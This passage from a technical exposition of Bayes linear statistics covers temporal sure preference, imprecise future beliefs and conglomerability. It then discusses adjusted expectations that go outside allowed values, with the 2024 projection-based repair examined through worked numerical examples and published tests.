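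The operator must satisfy a few conditions. The limit of a sum cannot exceed the sum of the limits, and multiplying a quantity by a positive number multiplies its limit by the same number. Some quantity must be certain to equal 1, and two quantities count as the same if their difference is certain to be zero.

L_t[X] is the highest price at which the person will be willing to buy X at time t, and U_t[X] is the lowest price at which they will be willing to sell it. Both are unknown today, so they are random quantities. Troffaes and Goldstein find the limits of an expression such as X − L_t[X] by replacing L_t with each coherent lower prevision the person could hold at time t and taking the extreme values.

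They then restate temporal sure preference in terms of deals. A deal is almost desirable if the person would accept it when paid any extra amount, however small. Under the restated principle, a deal that is certain to be almost desirable at time t is almost desirable now. One such deal is to buy X at the price L_t[X], because at time t the person will be willing to pay that price.

Troffaes and Goldstein prove that this principle is consistent with any present prices that avoid sure loss and never changes what those prices imply about the original quantities. The principle adds deals of the form Y − L_t[Y]. Suppose that these, combined with the deals the person already accepts, guaranteed a higher price for X. The guarantee would have to hold whatever the future prices were. But at those prices, a deal to buy Y at L_t[Y] has a lower prevision of zero, so it cannot contribute to the guarantee.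 The 2013 version of the proof also required that the person might later become certain of each possibility they distinguish today, a condition the 2022 version does not need.

The result is reassuring, but it also means that the principle cannot narrow the range of today's called-off prices.

If the person's later beliefs will be precise, the 2022 framework recovers the standard Bayes linear results. Troffaes and Goldstein allow squares and products of two quantities but no higher powers, because the expectations of all powers often determine a whole distribution, which they set out to avoid. Beliefs about tomorrow can be imprecise even when today's beliefs are precise. In the tank example, the variance of tomorrow's mean could be anything from 3.2 to 4.

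### What fails when future beliefs are imprecise

For ranges, the equality between today's mean and the expected later mean becomes a set of inequalities. Today's buying price for X can't be below today's buying price for L_t[X] or above today's buying price for U_t[X], and the same holds for selling prices. The inequalities don't limit how far the gap between buying and selling prices may be expected to grow. In the coin example, the person waiting for the friend's report values heads at exactly 50p, and knows that after the report they will buy only at 0 and sell only at £1. These prices satisfy every inequality, so temporal sure preference does not rule out dilation.

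The argument from squared penalties also fails for lower previsions. Troffaes and Goldstein cite a proof that no penalty always gives people a reason to report their lower previsions honestly. Troffaes and Goldstein can still bound the later lower variance, the smallest variance among the distributions the person will then consider, but they cannot bound the largest. They also found that the ranges of the means and variances do not determine the range of the expected squared error of a rule a + bD, so there is no simple formula for the best weights.

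Products cause a more basic difficulty. Suppose the person will buy the level for 9 and sell it for 11, and the product is the level times the surprise D − 10, which they will know by time t. If the surprise is 3, their buying price for the product is 3 × 9 = 27. If it is −3, they are in effect selling three tickets on the level, so the price is −3 × 11 = −33. A known factor therefore comes outside the lower prevision only if the person knows its sign. With precise beliefs, the buying and selling prices for the level are equal, so the sign does not matter.

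This directly affects the updating equations, because a covariance is an expectation of a product. Troffaes and Goldstein avoid the problem by allowing only sums when future beliefs are imprecise. They suggest splitting each known factor into its positive and negative parts, but the person would then have to specify much more. Their framework so far has no counterpart of the adjusted expectation for lower previsions.

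### Finite additivity and conglomerability

De Finetti's example, in which someone picks a whole number and each possible choice has probability zero, leads to conflicting conclusions when combined with conditioning. Suppose Ann and Ben each pick a whole number, and learning one person's number would still leave you giving probability zero to each possible choice by the other. If you learned that Ann had picked 1,000, you would be certain that Ben's number was larger, because only finitely many whole numbers are 1,000 or less and their total probability is zero. The same would be true whatever number Ann had picked. But if you learned Ben's number instead, you would be certain that Ann's was larger.

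The conditional probabilities that Ben's number is larger are all 1 in one set and all 0 in the other. Today's probability cannot equal both, so it must disagree with at least one set. An expectation is conglomerable if this never happens, meaning that it always lies within the range of its conditional expectations. Arguments that draw conclusions about today's beliefs from infinitely many called-off bets have to assume conglomerability.

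Goldstein's proof that today's mean equals the expected later mean uses only a single deal, so it does not need this assumption, even though the result looks like a case of it. You still violate temporal sure preference if you give Ben's number a probability of 1/2 of being larger and are also certain that you will condition on Ann's number tomorrow. The consistency theorem does not apply here, because it covers only prices for the original quantities, and you have added a firm belief about your own future opinion.

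## Adjusted expectations that fall outside the possible values, and the repairs proposed since 2024

After a gauge reading of 13, the man with the valve cannot coherently hold an expectation of 12.4, because his mean must lie between 8 and 12. His beliefs before the reading were coherent, and he gave that reading a probability of one in four, so neither those beliefs nor the data caused the problem.

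### A negative probability

The same thing can happen to a probability. Suppose someone gives an event a probability of 0.1. They are about to observe a quantity D, to which they give mean 0, variance 1 and covariance 0.2 with the event. If D turns out to be −1, the adjusted probability of the event is

0.1 + 0.2 × (−1) = −0.1

Someone who traded at that price would pay an opponent 10p to take a ticket that might also cost them £1.

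The stated numbers are coherent. For example, a person could hold them who thinks D is normal with mean 2 if the event happens and −2/9 if it does not, and variance 5/9 in both cases. After D = −1, Bayes' theorem gives that person a probability of about 0.00006 for the event. The adjusted probability is negative whenever D is below −0.5, which they expect 32% of the time.

The updating equation does not use the fact that a probability lies between 0 and 1. The same means, variances and covariance could describe a change in temperature, for which −0.1 would be a sensible estimate. The adjusted expectation is a straight line in D, and any line that isn't flat will cross a fixed limit if D can vary far enough. This line falls below 0 at D = −0.5 and rises above 1 at D = 4.5.

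Limits on the data don't always prevent this. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins, and the event is that both land heads. Its probability is 1/4, and its covariance with each coin's score is 1/8, so each score gets a weight of 1/2. If both coins land tails, the adjusted probability is

1/4 − 1/4 − 1/4 = −1/4

If both land heads it is only 3/4, although the event has certainly happened.

The remedy here is to use four 0-or-1 quantities as data, one for each combination of heads and tails. Exactly one of them equals 1, so the linear rule becomes ordinary conditioning. A coherent conditional expectation always lies within the range of possible values, and here it is 1 after two heads and 0 otherwise.

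For a continuous reading, the person could divide the range of D into bands and use one such quantity for each band. With ten bands, they would have to state nine probabilities for the bands and nine for the event happening together with a band. That is 18 numbers instead of a mean, a variance and a covariance. They would also lose any information about where in its band the reading fell.

### Setting negative values to zero

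A quicker repair is to replace −0.1 by 0. This always lowers the squared penalty, from 0.01 to 0 if the event does not happen and from 1.21 to 1 if it does. A rule that stops at zero is not linear, so it can do better than the best linear rule. For the person with the two normal distributions, stopping at zero reduces the expected squared error from 0.05 to about 0.045. The man with the valve can reduce his expected squared error from 0.8 to 0.72 by keeping his estimate between 8 and 12.

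Wilkinson gives a similar argument for variance matrices. An adjusted matrix with a negative eigenvalue implies a negative variance for some linear combination of the quantities. Replacing that eigenvalue with zero reduces the sum of squared differences between the matrix's entries and those of any valid matrix, so it is certain to reduce the penalty.

He calls this a "quick fix" and dislikes the result. The earlier invalid adjustment, with two variances of 0.6 and a covariance of 0.82, shows why. Its matrix has eigenvalues 1.42 and −0.22. Replacing −0.22 with zero makes all four entries 0.71, so the two quantities have a correlation of exactly 1 and the person claims to know their difference in advance, even though it had a variance of 0.2 in the sample.

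Wilkinson prefers to choose the data so that the adjusted matrix is always valid. One could split the sample matrix into parts, one for each eigenvector. Each part is a valid variance matrix, so any combination with positive weights is also valid. But the person would need to state beliefs about those parts, which generally do not follow from the beliefs they have already stated.

He treats a negative estimate of a positive quantity as the same kind of warning as an invalid matrix. In 1995 he wrote that Bayes linear theory still needed a way to handle constraints such as positivity.

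### Projecting onto the allowed set

In 2024 Astfalck, Bird and Williamson proposed a general method. The person states a set C of allowed answers, such as non-negative numbers, curves that never fall, or valid variance matrices. They calculate the adjusted expectation as usual, and if it lies outside C, they replace it with the point q in C that minimises

(E_d[X] − q)ᵀ var_D[X]⁻¹ (E_d[X] − q)

This is a squared distance in units of the remaining uncertainty, so a change of one centimetre counts for less in a quantity the person is still unsure about. C has exactly one nearest point if it includes its boundary and is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. For the man with the valve, C is the whole interval from 8 to 12, because a mean can lie between the two possible levels.

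With one quantity, the method simply moves the estimate to the nearest limit. The difference appears with two or more. Astfalck and colleagues give an example with two quantities that cannot be negative, each with mean 1 and variance 0.54. There are also two data, each with mean 1 and variance 1. The data turn out to be 3 and 6.5, and the updating equations give

adjusted expectations 1.68 and −1.17

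adjusted variances 0.380 and 0.423, adjusted covariance 0.123

The nearest allowed point is (2.02, 0). The first value moves as well because the two quantities still have a positive covariance after the data. If the second is higher than the person thought, the first is probably higher too. Raising the second by 1.17 therefore raises the first by

(0.123/0.423) × 1.17 = 0.34

The first estimate rises from 1.68 to 2.02, exactly as it would if the person observed that the second quantity was zero. The squared distance is 3.22 at (2.02, 0) and would be 3.55 at (1.68, 0).

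Astfalck and colleagues use the example to argue that reasonable prior beliefs can easily lead to impossible answers. But the second observation is 5.5 standard deviations above its mean, and the discrepancy of the data is 40, when its expected value is 2. Most people would question the prior beliefs before repairing the answer. The event with probability 0.1 supports their claim better, since an observation one standard deviation below the mean is enough to make the adjusted probability negative.

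### Shrinking the variance

The method also reduces the adjusted variance when the estimate has moved. Astfalck and colleagues require that the variance stay the same if the estimate did not have to move, never increase with the ordinary estimate's distance from the allowed set, and approach zero as that distance grows.

Their default rule first splits the move into the uncorrelated directions given by the eigenvectors of the adjusted variance matrix. If the move is z standard deviations long in some direction, the rule multiplies the variance in that direction by

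1/(1 + z²)

The formula is borrowed by analogy from Cantelli's inequality, where it gives the highest possible probability that a quantity exceeds its mean by at least z standard deviations. The inequality does not justify the formula as a rule for variances, because a bound on a probability does not determine a variance. Astfalck and colleagues accept that the choice of rule is a further belief, and suggest a slower reduction for heavy-tailed quantities.

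In the example, the move from (1.68, −1.17) to (2.02, 0) is 1.53 standard deviations in one direction and 0.93 in the other, so the multipliers are 0.30 and 0.54. The new variances are then 0.152 and 0.153, with a covariance of 0.005. The paper prints 0.106 and 0.0154, with a covariance of 0.0344, which the rule does not produce. (The paper's formula for z also contains the transpose of a matrix where Astfalck's slides from the same year have the inverse. Neither version gives the printed numbers.)

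The paper allows other ways of splitting the move, and the choice considerably changes the result. If the person takes the two quantities one after the other instead of using eigenvectors, the first quantity's variance becomes 0.29 or 0.35, depending on the order.

The requirement that the variance shrink towards zero is also debatable. It is reasonable if someone fully trusts the stated means and covariances, because an estimate far below zero then suggests that the true value is close to zero. But on Wilkinson's reading, such an estimate suggests that something is wrong with those beliefs, so the rule makes the person most confident when they have the most reason to doubt them.

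### When the adjusted variance has no inverse

The distance formula uses the inverse of the adjusted variance matrix, but that inverse does not exist if the person is certain of the value of some linear combination of the unknowns. Suppose two unknown shares must add up to 1. Their adjusted expectations are 1.2 and −0.2, both adjusted variances are 0.05, and the covariance is −0.05. The sum has zero variance, so any change to it should count as an infinite distance.

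With the Moore-Penrose inverse in the formula, by contrast, changes to the sum add nothing to the distance. The shares (1.4, 0) would then be at distance zero from (1.2, −0.2), although they add up to 1.4. The person should instead consider only points that keep the sum at 1, and the nearest of these without a negative share is (1, 0). If no allowed point preserves everything the person is certain of, their beliefs, the data and the limits contradict one another, and no projection exists.

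### Tests on curves, trees and deaths

Astfalck and colleagues tested the method on six curves that never fall, repeating a study that Lin and Dunson published in 2014. For each curve they generated 100 data sets, each with 100 equally spaced points and normal errors with a standard deviation of 1.

They compared three estimates. The first came from an ordinary Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves under which the values at any set of points are jointly normal. Its mean equals the adjusted expectation here, so the mean curve can fall. The second was the projection of that mean onto curves that never fall. The third was Lin and Dunson's method, which draws many curves from the Gaussian process and projects each one, using ordinary distance.

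| Curve | Error, unconstrained | Error, projected mean | Error, Lin and Dunson | Seconds, projected mean | Seconds, Lin and Dunson |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 5.5 |
| Sinusoidal | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.8 |
| Step | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 3.1 |
| Linear | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.4 |
| Exponential | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 2.2 |
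| Logistic | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 1.5 |

The errors are root mean squared errors. Projection improved on the unconstrained estimate for every curve, most of all for the flat and exponential ones. It was about as accurate as Lin and Dunson's method except on the step curve, where it was worse.

The projection was also 13 to 75 times faster, but it gives only one curve and a variance matrix, while Lin and Dunson's times are for 1,000 sampled curves. From those samples, a user can work out the uncertainty of any feature, such as where the curve passes 4. The reported errors measure only the curve's accuracy, so they are no evidence for the 1/(1 + z²) rule.

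Astfalck and colleagues also tried drawing curves from the Gaussian process and keeping only those that never fall. This took minutes, and for 89% of the step data sets, none of the 1,000 draws qualified. This method is a weak competitor, and specialised methods have continued to appear. *Fast Gaussian Processes under Monotonicity Constraints* (2025) aims for speed on the same problem, and *Positive, monotone, and convex Gaussian process regression with Laplacian eigenfunctions* (2026) also covers positivity and convexity constraints.

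The second test used a simulator of how British landowners respond to subsidies for planting trees. Its six inputs are five rates of payment and a total budget, and its output is the total area planted, which cannot fall, for each of 150 years. Astfalck and colleagues built an emulator from 366 runs and predicted the results of two held-back policies. Projection reduced the error from 2.86 to 1.72 million hectares for one policy and from 2.10 to 1.90 million for the other, and took about half a second.

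Two policies are too few to show how much projection usually helps. The size of the errors is also puzzling. Astfalck's slides plot the planted area on a scale that ends at 5 million hectares, and the emulator's standard deviations on one that ends at 500,000. If the errors really are root mean squares, the unconstrained predictions were typically wrong by at least four standard deviations.

The third example is a map of COVID-19 deaths on 17 June 2020. Astfalck and colleagues used counts from 354 local authority districts to estimate mean daily deaths in 376, including those in Wales and Buckinghamshire, where the counts were missing. The ordinary update gave negative estimates for some districts. Projection removed the negative values and changed the estimates for many neighbouring districts. The example shows that the method works on a large map, but there were no known true values to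 compare the estimates with.

The prior beliefs in that example were already incoherent. They give each district's mean daily deaths an expectation of 0 and a variance of 1. Deaths must lie between 0 and the population, and under the variance limit for bounded quantities, an expectation of 0 then requires a variance of 0. Projecting the adjusted expectations onto the possible values hides this mistake without correcting it.

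### Bayesian inference as optimisation

Astfalck and colleagues place their method within generalised Bayesian inference, a family of methods that treat updating as an optimisation problem. In 2016 Bissiri, Holmes and Walker showed that Bayes' theorem gives the distribution q that minimises

(expected loss under q) + (divergence of q from the prior)

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that each parameter value gives to the data. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far q departs from the prior. Users who distrust their probability model can substitute a different loss, such as one less sensitive to outliers.

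On this view, a method of inference consists of a geometry, a measure of closeness and a set of permitted solutions. Ordinary Bayesian inference uses a probability measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the set of probability distributions. The Bayes linear approach uses a belief structure, squared length and the straight-line functions of the data. Astfalck and colleagues change only the permitted solutions.

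An update can belong to this family without producing a rational belief. In *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, McAlinn and Takanashi (2026) distinguish belief posteriors, which are conditional beliefs under a joint probability model, from decision posteriors, which are rules for choosing an action after seeing the data. They prove that an update based on a loss is a belief posterior only if the loss is the negative log-likelihood of some model, up to scale and a term that depends only on the data. Any other loss gives a decision posterior, which can be coherent as a decision without being a belief.

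Their theorem is about probability distributions, so it does not directly classify the Bayes linear projection. But one can ask the same question about the projection.

### Projection in full Bayesian analyses

Some users of full probability models also prefer to apply constraints afterwards. *A Projection-Based Approach to Bayesian Age Estimation under Stratigraphic Constraints* (Bouafia, Philippe and Guérin, 2026) studies the dating of archaeological layers, where a lower layer must be at least as old as the one above it. The usual software puts this order into the prior by treating every ordered set of dates within some period as equally likely.

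That prior strongly favours long durations. For n samples, the expected gap between the oldest and the youngest is (n − 1)/(n + 1) of the whole period, so with 20 samples and a period of 1,000 years it is 905 years. Bouafia and colleagues prove that if all the samples are really the same age and the measurement errors are normal, the estimated duration approaches the full period, rather than zero, as the number of samples grows.

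One repair is to ignore the order when calculating the posterior, then project each posterior draw onto the nearest correctly ordered dates, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Suppose a draw puts an upper layer at 5,200 years old and the layer below it, which should be older, at 5,000, with standard deviations of 100 and 50. The second date gets four times the weight, and both become 5,040. In simulations this greatly reduced the bias.

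The result is good evidence against that prior, but weaker evidence against putting constraints into priors at all. In 2001, Nicholls and Jones had already proposed a prior that makes every duration equally likely, although in these applications it works only when the samples form a single ordered chain.

Projecting draws also has the odd effect of putting probability on the limit itself. In the example with two non-negative quantities, normal distributions that ignore the limit would give the second quantity a 96% chance of being negative, so projecting the draws would give it a 96% chance of being exactly zero. *Constrained Weighted Bayesian Bootstrap* (2026) describes such after-the-fact transformations as a "reasonable heuristic", but proposes solving a constrained optimisation problem for each draw instead.

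### An update or a correction?

Coherence supports part of the repair. A person who knows the limits can be sure, before seeing any data, that they will prefer an allowed estimate to an impossible one. Under temporal sure preference, they should therefore not plan to adopt the impossible one.

But this argument doesn't determine which allowed estimate to adopt. Under the ordinary sum of squared penalties, (1.68, 0) and (2.02, 0) both give a smaller penalty than (1.68, −1.17) for every possible pair of non-negative values, but neither is better than the other for every pair. Choosing (2.02, 0) requires the further judgement that distances should depend on the adjusted variance. That is a sensible use of the stated covariances, and better than ignoring them, but it goes beyond what the person has said.

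The choice would have a firmer basis if the constraint were an equation. *Energy-preserving Bayesian model reduction* (2026) proves that for linear equations in a model with normal distributions, three approaches give the same posterior: building the constraint into the prior, treating it as an exact observation, and imposing it on the optimisation. With an inequality, the approaches give different answers. Conditioning normal distributions on both quantities being non-negative gives means of 2.09 and 0.26, whereas the projected answer, (2.02, 0), is the most probable pair of values under the conditioned distribution.

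The way Astfalck and colleagues handle further data also suggests a correction. Suppose the person who gave the event an adjusted probability of −0.1 now observes a second quantity, which has mean 0, variance 1 and covariance 0.15 with the event, and is uncorrelated with D. Its observed value is 1. Updating from −0.1 gives 0.05, the same as using both data at once. Updating from the repaired value of 0 gives 0.15, so the answer would depend on the order of the data. Astfalck and colleagues avoid this by projecting only the answer they report and keeping the unrepaired value for later updates, so the person reports 0 but continues to calculate from −0.1.

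The reported mean and variance can also conflict. After D = −1, the ordinary adjusted variance of the event is 0.05, and the shrinking rule reduces it to 0.042, but an event with probability 0 has variance 0. Treating 0 as an estimate and 0.042 as its expected squared error avoids the conflict. Then 0 is no longer the price at which the person must be willing to sell a ticket on the event.
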